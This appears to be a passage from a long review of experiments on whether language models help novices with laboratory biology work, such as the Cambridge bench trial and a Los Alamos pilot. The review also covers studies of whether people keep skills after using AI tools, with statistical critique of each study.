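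A better analysis uses one number per person for each task, the furthest step that person reached. Hong and colleagues also did this, with much less dramatic results. They estimated the probability that the models had helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is decent evidence that the models helped people make progress, and it may explain why researchers who look only at final results could miss the help.

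They also pooled the results from all five tasks, using a statistical model that treated the tasks as related examples of laboratory work, so that results from each informed the estimates for the others. The model also accounted for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that access to LLMs multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%.

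By coincidence, 2.62 is also the upper limit for the core sequence. The two figures mean different things, because the pooled one is for a single task and gains on single tasks can multiply. If a project needed three tasks, success at one didn't affect the others, and a model raised the chance of success at each by a factor of 1.42, the chance of finishing would rise by

1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9

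The effect on a whole project can therefore exceed the upper limit for one task. The pooled analysis doesn't suggest that this happened in the trial, though. For the core sequence, the ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Analyses like these are less credible because the researchers chose them after seeing the data. The registered comparison slightly favored the control group, while the later ones mostly favored the models. Even honest researchers can drift toward an analysis that shows an effect, and readers can't know what they would have tried next if the pooled estimate had come out below 1. Hong and colleagues limited the problem by labeling the pooled analysis as post hoc, publishing their code and fitting four versions of the statistical model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

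The significant result for growing cells among people with good attendance is also somewhat weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.025 suggests, although the researchers had planned that comparison. They tested only for benefit, and testing for a difference in either direction would have roughly doubled the p-value. They also did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each a measure of a separate skill.

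The pooled estimate of 1.42 is most useful as a starting point for the next trial. The planners of that trial could register the same analysis in advance, which would give readers much less reason to discount the result.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A few months before the Active Site results came out, Romero-Severson and colleagues reported a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and gave five of them, chosen at random, ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. The task was a common three-day procedure in which bacteria take up a piece of DNA and make a harmless protein from it. Each person had two attempts.

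On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the failures came on the second day. After two attempts, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. But the researchers had defined success by a chemical test for the protein, which confirmed only three and two.

Even a real effect is almost impossible to establish with groups this small. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap of three against one or larger in its favor would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. A significant result would have required a gap of at least four against none or five against one. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small to establish an effect, and they describe the results only as consistent with uplift.

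They also let an expert help anyone in either group who got stuck. This suited their aim of watching people attempt as many steps as possible, but it makes the success rates hard to interpret, because the expert may have contributed to some of the control group's successes. Hong and colleagues withheld all technical help, so their control group gives a much better idea of what novices can do with the internet alone.

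The two studies had opposite problems. Too many people at Los Alamos succeeded without ChatGPT, and Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that almost nobody in the control group should be able to complete a good task. The core sequence in Cambridge met that requirement, but the result was still unclear because almost nobody in the model group could complete it either. A very hard task works well if many people can complete it only with the model's help, but a task of medium difficulty is more likely to detect a modest benefit.

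Romero-Severson and colleagues' partial solution is to split the work into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. In Cambridge, 34 people in the control group and 24 in the model group never qualified to try producing the virus. If the researchers had given them ready-grown cells, all 153 could have tried, and the comparison for that task would not have depended on who could grow cells.

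They are less convincing on how many people to recruit. They reject statistical power as a guide and suggest considering how likely an attacker would be to give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group with the model should have about 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that happen about 1% of the time. But even with 100 people, there is a 37% chance of seeing no such success.

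### Cost, staffing and timing

The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The organizer's post for METR compares this with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice biology questions, and an estimated $0.4 million for a well-known virology test. Researchers can rerun a benchmark, but not a trial, on each new model almost for free. However, the post argues that benchmarks lose much of their value once models outscore experts, which often happens within months.

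The organizer considers the shortage of people who can run such a trial well a bigger obstacle than money. This is one insider's view, in a post that also advertises jobs at Active Site, but it fits the timetable. The laboratory sessions took only eight weeks of a project that occupied four people for more than a year. The team also had to design and test the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants.

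Companies released four frontier models during the trial, including GPT-5, which the researchers added about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they added in the final week. The results therefore mostly describe older models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, so it cannot run a trial like this before every launch.

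The organizer's proposed twice-yearly trials would instead check whether benchmarks are a good guide, and benchmarks would cover the models released in between. Some models would therefore be on the market for months before anyone tested them at the bench. The organizer thinks that may be tolerable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can still tighten the safeguards if a trial goes badly. It wouldn't be tolerable for a release that can't be undone, such as a powerful model that people can download.

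Romero-Severson and colleagues propose something similar. They would run one or more large trials, record exactly where the model helped or misled people, and turn those moments into test questions for later models. The questions would at least come from problems that real novices had at the bench. They might still go out of date, since a new model could help in places where the old one had been useless and no question had been written.

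### Bench trials since then

UK AISI has also tested novices in the laboratory. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices with an LLM "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. These findings are consistent with the Cambridge result, though they sound more alarming. Novices in Cambridge also succeeded at hard tasks, and 42 of the 76 people in the control group grew cells without a model.

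No one appears to have published a bench trial using 2026 models, though Active Site says it plans to repeat its own. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they think future trials could find more uplift. But the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the model group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat. If they are right, another trial with about 76 people per group would again be far too small to give a clear answer.

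*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, proposes testing a different arrangement, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory that takes orders online carries it out. According to the commentary, the physical barriers in the Cambridge trial would then largely disappear. That seems right for growing cells, which takes manual skill. It is less clear for assembling DNA, where participants first had to work out on a computer which pieces to use. People with models did slightly worse on that task than people without them, and a trained technician who received the wrong design might simply carry it out without correcting it.

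## Finding out why help worked or failed

In the Cambridge trial, people with models did slightly worse than the control group at assembling DNA. This is odd because the task begins with choosing pieces of DNA on a computer, where a chatbot should be most useful. The success rates alone don't show why it happened. The models may have given bad advice, or participants may have asked poor questions, rejected good answers or made mistakes at the bench. A better model would correct the bad advice but might do little to prevent mistakes at the bench.

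### Tracing a failure to its source

To tell these causes apart, researchers need records of each step from the user's question to the finished work, and usually a follow-up test.

| What went wrong | Records needed | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked badly | Chat logs, and any files the user had but didn't share | Ask the same model again with the missing details, and see whether it now answers correctly |
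| The model was wrong | Chat logs and an expert's answer | Ask again with full details, and see whether it is still wrong |
| The user ignored or misjudged a right answer | Chat logs, notebooks, orders for materials | Compare the model's advice with what the user ordered and did |
| The user's hands failed | Notebooks, samples, instrument readings | Have a skilled technician follow the user's plan, and see whether it works |

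The first two causes can be hard to separate. If a beginner asks why her bread is dense and doesn't mention that her kitchen is cold, the model may tell her to knead longer. She asked badly, but a good baker would have asked about the temperature. Researchers should decide how to classify such cases before reading the logs. One reasonable rule is to count them as model failures whenever a competent human adviser would have asked for the missing fact.

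Poor manual technique is the hardest cause to establish. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues logged participants' chats and searches, collected their notebooks and kept the results of tests on their samples. But notebooks include only the mistakes people notice, and someone who contaminates a sample rarely writes that down. Researchers therefore tend to infer poor technique when they can find no other explanation. If they overlook bad advice, they wrongly attribute its effects to lack of skill.

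For written questions, researchers can also record how an answer develops. At regular intervals, Zhang and colleagues collected participants' notes, confidence and best guess. If someone's guess was right before they consulted a model and wrong afterward, the model probably misled them. If the guess stayed wrong after the model had given the right answer, the user didn't recognize the right answer. The researchers also used language models to look for 28 kinds of behavior in what participants wrote, such as deferring to the AI or working independently. They didn't give these language models information about which participants had used AI.

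### Recounting the DNA task

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND used the notebooks and chat transcripts from the Cambridge trial to work out where people with access to AI models had failed at assembling DNA. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a list of 17, choose a method for joining them, and then join them in the laboratory.

Sixty of the 77 people with models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right, so their orders don't show that they knew which pieces they needed. Counting them as correct made the bench work look like the main obstacle, because only 12 people (21% of 56) went on to succeed.

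Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked which pieces each person had actually used in their last attempt.

| Stage | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the model group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Thirty-one people had a design that could not have worked, however skilled they were, while only 17 failed with a workable one. Of the 29 people with a workable design, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the success rate based on the original count.

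Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, because the 31 others might have failed at the bench even with the right design. People who work out the right design are probably more careful or more able than those who don't. If none of the 31 would have succeeded with the right design, the rate for everyone who requested materials would be 12/60, or 20%. The true rate is probably between 20% and 41%.

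Counting only the last attempt may also make the rate too high. A participant could have started with the right pieces, botched the bench work, concluded that the pieces were wrong and switched to others. This would count as a design failure in the recount, even though the original problem was the bench work. Researchers could check for this by coding every attempt. A better test would be to give a random half of participants the correct design and see how many succeed, because the group doing the bench work would then not be limited to people who had already solved the design problem.

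Some of the 17 who failed with a workable design may have had enough manual skill but followed bad advice about a later step or run out of time. The 41% is therefore an estimate of how often people succeeded at the bench with the help available in 2025, and better advice could raise it.

These counts cover only people with models, and a fair comparison needs the same recount for the control group, in which 14 people succeeded. Hong and colleagues reported that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, although people with models placed their first orders sooner. But an order that includes the right pieces among several wrong ones doesn't reliably show what someone used. If the control group chose unworkable designs just as often, the models only failed to prevent a common beginner's mistake, but if it did so less often, the models may have led people into that mistake.

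The transcripts contain a lot of bad advice, and both teams found that the models frequently got the design task wrong. Hong and colleagues add that participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for growing cells, the task on which the models seemed to help most. Model errors therefore probably caused many of the 31 design failures. But to attribute all 31 to the models, researchers would have to find the wrong advice in each person's log and show that the person followed it.

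### Whether newer models still make these mistakes

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make certain mistakes, such as recommending the wrong pieces or the wrong method. The 2026 models also handle low-quality prompts much better than the 2025 models did. Novices often leave out important details, so the second improvement may matter more to them than the first.

Putting old questions to a new model is a fair test only for the first question in a conversation, because every later message responds to something the old model wrote. If a newer model had asked for a missing file at the start, for example, the rest of the conversation would have gone differently. Better answers to old questions are good evidence that the advice has improved, but they can't show how many more people would have succeeded.

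Old findings about what models can't do are often a poor guide to what current models can do. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% as expired, meaning that the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings were about things that earlier models couldn't do well. For example, 55% of the references in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT in 2023 were fake, while recent models rarely invent any. Models have also largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them, which should help novices who object to good advice.

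The newest models still fail at harder design work most of the time. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan the copying and assembly of DNA from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system, passed 27% of the time on the 50 tasks that required a full protocol. Given ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 at least once. Someone who could recognize a working plan among ten would therefore get one for up to 72% of the tasks, while a novice who takes the first plan would get one about 27% of the time.

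The model usually failed in *BenchBench-Cloning* because it skipped a check that experienced molecular biologists make routinely, and rarely because it lacked basic knowledge. Similarly, one-sentence hints were often enough to correct agents on the experimental decisions that Reilly and colleagues studied. A developer might fix such errors by training a model to check its own plans, but until then an expert can supply the check and a novice probably can't. The Cambridge task was easier because Hong and colleagues had simplified the work and participants chose from a short list. A 2026 model could well solve that task reliably and still fail at more realistic ones.

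### What participants did with the models

People in the Cambridge trial averaged 23 prompts a day to the models, but 40% never uploaded an image. The training course had covered image tools, and much of the work involved judging how something looked. If a participant describes cells only as "a bit cloudy", the model lacks details that a photograph might have provided.

Heavier use didn't predict success either. Hong and colleagues measured how much text each person exchanged with the models per session and compared it with success at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.39, but its confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could be associated with much higher odds of success or somewhat lower ones. For uploading images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

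Apart from their wide intervals, these comparisons are hard to interpret because participants chose how much to use the models. People whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help and send photographs of the dead cells, which could hide a real benefit. A future trial could ask a random subset of participants to upload photographs at set points, which would show whether the images help. Hong and colleagues also suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than their four-hour course taught.

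Nonverbal reasoning did seem to matter. People who scored higher on a test of it were more likely to grow cells successfully, with an odds ratio of 1.95 in the control group and 1.84 in the model group. Only the first ratio is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, and Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models changed how much this ability mattered. This suggests that the models did not make up for weaker reasoning.

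Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues think that watching someone work conveys sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. That seems right, but the rating compares YouTube with each model separately. If participants split their votes among models from three companies, YouTube could come first even if most people found chatbots more helpful. Asking participants to choose between YouTube and all the models together would have shown which they found more helpful.

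Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped less, while the control group increasingly believed that models would have helped them. The groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the shift to the models' limitations. But participants may have underrated the models, since the group using them grew cells about six days sooner on average. The programmers in METR's first trial, by contrast, overrated their AI tools.

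### When checking makes the answer worse

Most participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' question-answering study tried to check the answers, yet those who deferred more tended to score higher, perhaps because checking spoiled some right answers. The earlier formula for success with a model left out that possibility, and adding it gives

A = q × (1 − s) + (1 − q) × c

As before, q is the chance that the model's answer is right and c is the chance that the user fixes a wrong one. The new term, s, is the chance that the user spoils a right one. Checking helps only if (1 − q) × c is larger than q × s.

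On the human pathogens test, novices without models got about 10% of the questions right, so they would plausibly fix about 10% of a model's errors. The table shows how much spoiling would cancel that benefit.

| Chance that the model is right (q) | Checking does harm if the user spoils more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% of right answers |
| 40% | 15% of right answers |
| 90% | About 1% of right answers |

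The average model got about 41% of the pathogen questions right, so checking its answers would have helped a novice only if they were fairly careful. A user loses little by doubting a model that is nearly always wrong, as the 2025 models may have been on parts of the DNA task. If the model is nearly always right, a novice should overrule it only with very good evidence, such as a result they can test.

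The link between deference and higher scores doesn't prove that checking the model's answers did harm. People may defer more on questions where the model's explanation is convincing, and those may also be the questions it gets right. A trial could test this by randomly assigning users either to accept the model's answer unless they find a specific error or to verify everything.

### Reading raw laboratory evidence

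If a model can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment, the novice doesn't have to describe it. Most older tests don't reliably show whether models can do this. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work, where experiments fail and observations conflict. In November 2026 the company introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data.

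OpenAI built the tasks with Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report. The tasks include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. A model has to read the data, notice errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

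That is a large improvement, but OpenAI cautions that it doesn't make the models' laboratory judgment reliable. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns in the data but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies. These errors partly canceled out, leaving its total only about 12% too high, so a user who compared only the totals could easily overlook them.

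BioBasicsBench also starts after someone has collected the evidence. A novice first has to realize that something needs photographing, include the right comparison sample and get the picture in focus. The benchmark score is therefore a better estimate of how much a model could help a well-organized user than of how much it would help the 40% in Cambridge who never sent a picture.

Having robots do the lab work is another way to separate poor judgment from poor manual skill. DeepTech also describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, a benchmark in which an international team connected seven models to automated laboratories. The models proposed mixtures of solutions, machines made and measured them, and the models decided what to try next. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 out of 100 at finding good mixtures in simulation but about 16 with real equipment. On the hardest mixing task, none of the 54 runs met the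 strict standard.

Some of this came from equipment errors, and some from how the models interpreted the results. In certain runs, the researchers secretly introduced an error in the amounts of liquid the machines dispensed. The models got back to their target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. In one run, Claude noticed that an old mixture now gave a different result, but it kept combining measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi noticed a similar discrepancy and dismissed it as noise. If a novice had gone through the same failures, an observer might have blamed the novice's manual skill. The work was simple chemistry, so it can't show how often this happens in biology, but it does show that some of the difficulty of working with real materials remains when machines do the handling.

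### How much better models could have changed the result

The recount allows an estimate of how a 2026 model might have changed the result of the Cambridge trial. If the model had given all 60 people who requested materials the right design, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The success rate would have been 32% in the model group, compared with 18% in the control group, a significant difference by the trial's own test (p ≈ 0.04). If only 20% had succeeded, which is the low estimate, there would have been 12 successes, the same as in the trial. Correct design advice could therefore have made no difference on this task, or as much as doubled the number of successes.

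Good designs for the DNA task would probably not have made the main result significant. Fourteen people with models grew cells and then produced a virus, and four of them also assembled the DNA. The other ten lacked only the DNA task. If all ten had failed because of a bad design, and 41% of them would have succeeded with a good one, about four more people would have completed the full sequence. That would have brought the total to eight, but the trial needed at least 13 for a significant result. More than 41% of the ten might have succeeded, since they had already managed two difficult tasks, but nine of them would have had to succeed for the total to reach 13.

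The larger obstacle was that 63 of the 77 people never produced a virus. Twenty-four didn't grow cells well enough to qualify, and the other 39 qualified but didn't succeed. Better models could help some of these people by diagnosing problems from photographs or warning them about common mistakes. The results for growing cells suggest that written advice can help even with physical work. But a model can't practice for its user or diagnose a problem that nobody mentions or photographs. People would also still have had to fit failed and repeated attempts into eight weeks of four-hour sessions.

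## Testing users again without the tool

In the Cambridge trial, Hong and colleagues measured whether novices could grow cells with a model's help, but not whether they could have done it again without one. To find that out, researchers let people work with a model for a while, then take it away and test them again. They compare the results with those of a control group that practiced for the same time without the model.

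The control group matters because practice itself teaches people something. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews such trials and separates two quantities: how good the assisted work is, and how much a person's unaided ability changes between a first test and a later one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone scores 40% on a first test without help. After practice, the control group scores 60%. The others score 90% while they have the model, and their score without it could mean several things:

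| Score without the model | What happened |
|---|---|
| 75% | Skill learned: the model taught them more than practicing alone would have |
| 60% | Skill borrowed: they learned as much as the control group, and the other 30 points depended on the model |
| 45% | Skill never formed: they improved, but missed most of what practice would have taught them |
| 30% | Skill lost: they are worse than when they started |

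Results can reflect both learning and reliance on the model. The people who score 75% without the model have learned something, but the 15 points they lost when it was removed came from the model. Without the first test, researchers can't tell whether people lost a skill or never developed it.

### Consultants doing data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on work the firm would normally give to data scientists. They randomly assigned 986 consultants in spring 2024, of whom 573 began the experiment and 487 finished both tasks. One group had GPT-4 through ChatGPT and about 20 minutes of training on it. The control group had similar training on public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions.

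Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three:

- Coding: write Python code to clean and combine two files of customer data and find the top five customers.
- Statistics: find the mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting who will take out a mortgage, and interpret graphs.
- Prediction: use past soccer results to estimate how predictable each match was.

The designers chose tasks on which ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would get the answer wrong if left to work alone. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gives the average scores relative to theirs, in percentage points:

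| Task | Control group | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 |

Consultants with ChatGPT did clearly worse than the data scientists on statistics and prediction. On coding, the confidence interval runs from about 30 points behind the data scientists to 2 points ahead, so the two groups may have done equally well. But the coding score gives credit for each correct step. Wiles and colleagues had planned to count only complete answers, and changed the scoring because so few people finished. Only five consultants with ChatGPT got the whole coding task right, and nobody in the control group did.

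Both groups then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the people who had used it did no better. Four of the questions, including one on the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, were too easy to show much learning, since between 73% and 91% of the control group got each of them right. The fifth, about filtering data in Python, was harder. About 35% of each group answered it correctly, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 8 points. ChatGPT had raised coding scores by 49 points, so this is fair evidence that most of the gain depended on having the tool, though one question can't cover everything people might have learned about Python.

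The consultants didn't take a technical test beforehand, so the equal scores could mean that both groups learned something or that neither did. The earlier version of the paper concluded that people retained "little to no knowledge". The current version says only that there is no evidence that ChatGPT users answered better, a claim the study's design better supports.

Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that lets people lift more, but only while they are wearing it. They use the comparison to separate two meanings of "upskilling": becoming able to do a task with a new technology, and learning enough to do it without one. The consultants were upskilled only in the first sense. In Fortune (2024), members of the team called them "augmented" but not "reskilled".

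The exoskeleton comparison leaves out the danger of unnoticed errors. Someone wearing an exoskeleton can usually see whether the box has left the floor, but a consultant may not notice that an analysis is wrong, as BCG acknowledges in its account of the trial. Using ChatGPT also seems to have made people trust it too much. Afterward, its users were 5 to 10 points more confident than the control group that GPT-4 could solve four problems it almost never solved.

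### School mathematics, with and without guardrails

A trial in a Turkish high school found that practicing with AI could leave students worse off than practicing alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or laptops.

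The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practicing. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, along with instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives results that work out as follows:

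| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 5 percentage points (confidence interval about 1 to 10). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores. Both tools narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but not in the exam.

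The students misjudged these effects. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

GPT Base might have lowered exam scores by giving wrong answers, since it got the practice problems right only 51% of the time. Or students might have copied its answers and missed the practice. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues favor the second explanation. Their estimates imply an exam loss of about 3.5 points, roughly two-thirds of the total loss, even on topics where the chatbot made no mistakes, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The success of GPT Tutor doesn't show which explanation is right because, unlike GPT Base, it both had the right solutions and withheld them.

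*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the two on fractions, the researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5, the correct solution to every practice problem. They removed the assistant without warning after 11 or 12 problems and set three more. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, while the control group solved 74%. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with the assistant could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had help, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% against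 89%. People did worse even after using an assistant that had the right answers, so the assistant's errors can't be the whole explanation.

These results may reflect effort as much as skill, since people are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Participants could skip problems and were paid the same whether or not their answers were right. In both fraction experiments, people who had used the assistant skipped more often, though the difference was significant only in the first. If they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain about half of the gap. Paying for correct answers, or testing people again the next day, would help show whether they had lost skill or patience.

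In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Both groups of users had done about equally well on the first test, but it had only three easy problems, so those who asked for hints may still have been more able or more interested.

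### Programmers learning a new library

At work, people often learn while trying to finish something. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

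The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the programmers with AI learned less, and they finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. But all of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

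Nobody had used Trio before, so the gap reflects skill that never formed. It was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognize them.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted those with AI into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
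|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the control group, and they took less time than any group except those who had the assistant write everything. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to work. Curious programmers may ask more questions and learn more with any tool. A trial could test this by randomly limiting some people to conceptual questions.

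In two pilots on another recruitment platform, 35% and then about 25% of the control group used AI when they were supposed to work without it, the second time despite a stricter warning. Some also used it in the quiz. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record screens and confirm that people were following the rules. An unsupervised test "without AI" may therefore measure what people can do with AI's help rather than their own skill.

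### A tutor that did teach

In a Harvard physics course, students learned more from an AI tutor than in class. The physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller led the trial in fall 2023 and published the final results in 2025. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), 194 students took part. One group had a lesson with the tutor at home while the other had a lesson in class, and the next week they switched. Students took a test before and after each lesson. They averaged 4.4 after the lesson with the tutor and 3.6 after the one in class.

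The comparison was demanding because the class already used active learning, in which students work on problems together and an instructor gives feedback. According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and the feedback notes he had prepared for class.

The published paper says that the median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), a re-analysis that borrows the paper's title, shows that this depends on an odd calculation. The physicists subtracted the median first-test score for all students, 2.75, from each group's later median:

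4.5 − 2.75 = 1.75 with the tutor

3.5 − 2.75 = 0.75 in class

If we instead compare each student's later score with their earlier one, the median gain is 1.58 for the tutor group and 1.21 for the other group, so the tutor's advantage is about 30%, which is still useful. But the Gazette doesn't make clear whether students could open the tutor during the final test. If they could, some of the gain may reflect the tutor's help on the test rather than what students had learned.

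Fan reviews two trials that checked whether effects last. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week, mainly among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

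Several things differed between the trials:

| Trial | Help available | Comparison | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, GPT Base | Answers, often wrong | Textbook and notes | Worse |
| School mathematics, GPT Tutor | Hints based on teachers' solutions | Textbook and notes | No clear difference |
| Fractions | Correct answers or hints | No help | Worse |
| Trio library | Complete code or explanations | Working without AI | Worse |
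| Data science | Guidance that people had to correct | Public websites | No clear difference |
| Harvard physics | A planned lesson with feedback | An expert-led class | Better, if the tutor was off |

People seem to learn more when they still have to do the thinking. That can't be the only factor, since GPT Tutor also withheld answers and its users learned no more than the control group. In Turkey, students used it to practice topics that a teacher had just reviewed, when much of the teaching was already done, whereas at Harvard the AI tutor taught the lesson. Withholding help can also backfire. In another trial that Fan describes, with 329 students, the odds that a student would revise their work were about three times as high with direct feedback as with prompts to reflect.

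### What each result implies about where the expertise was

When people keep a skill after the tool is gone, they have gained some of the expertise, regardless of who had it first. The Harvard students probably kept physics knowledge that came from their instructors through the tutor.

Skill that users lose without the tool could belong to the tool alone or to the user and tool together. The consultants couldn't do the coding task alone, and neither could ChatGPT, which suggests that they divided the work. To confirm this, researchers would need to know how many of the ten steps ChatGPT could get right by itself. If it could match its users' score, the users may have contributed very little.

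GPT Tutor shows that a tool can supply expertise without supplying answers. Its users had to finish each problem themselves, yet their 36-point lead during practice disappeared in the exam. They could carry out a step once the tutor had pointed to it, but apparently hadn't learned to choose the next step themselves, which is a large part of mathematical expertise.

If users never developed a skill, the expertise was in the tool, and by relying on it they lost a chance to learn. Finished work can't show whether someone learned or copied, so *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks at the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Signs of AI-reliant practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major contests. The study suggests that contests that ban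 AI pick out the people who use it to learn. But these are correlations, and strong programmers might have improved quickly however they practiced.

People's scores with a model are therefore a poor predictor of what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that scores with AI systematically overestimated how well people did afterward without it.

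### When it matters whether people retain the skill

For someone who always has the model, it may hardly matter. The shopkeeper who repairs her sales script with a chatbot wants correct totals, and she can ask again next month, much as Otto can open his notebook. How much retention matters depends on how often she has access:

average success = a × success with the model + (1 − a) × success without it

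Here a is the share of tasks for which the model is available. Suppose two people both succeed 90% of the time with a model, but without it one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. If they have the model for 99% of tasks (a = 0.99), their average success rates are 89.7% and 89.5%. If they have it for half (a = 0.5), the rates are 75% and 65%.

People can lose access to an AI tool because of an outage, an employer's rules, or a company's decision to close their account or refuse a kind of request. Those who have learned the skill can continue, perhaps more slowly, while those who relied on the tool for it have to find another model or stop.

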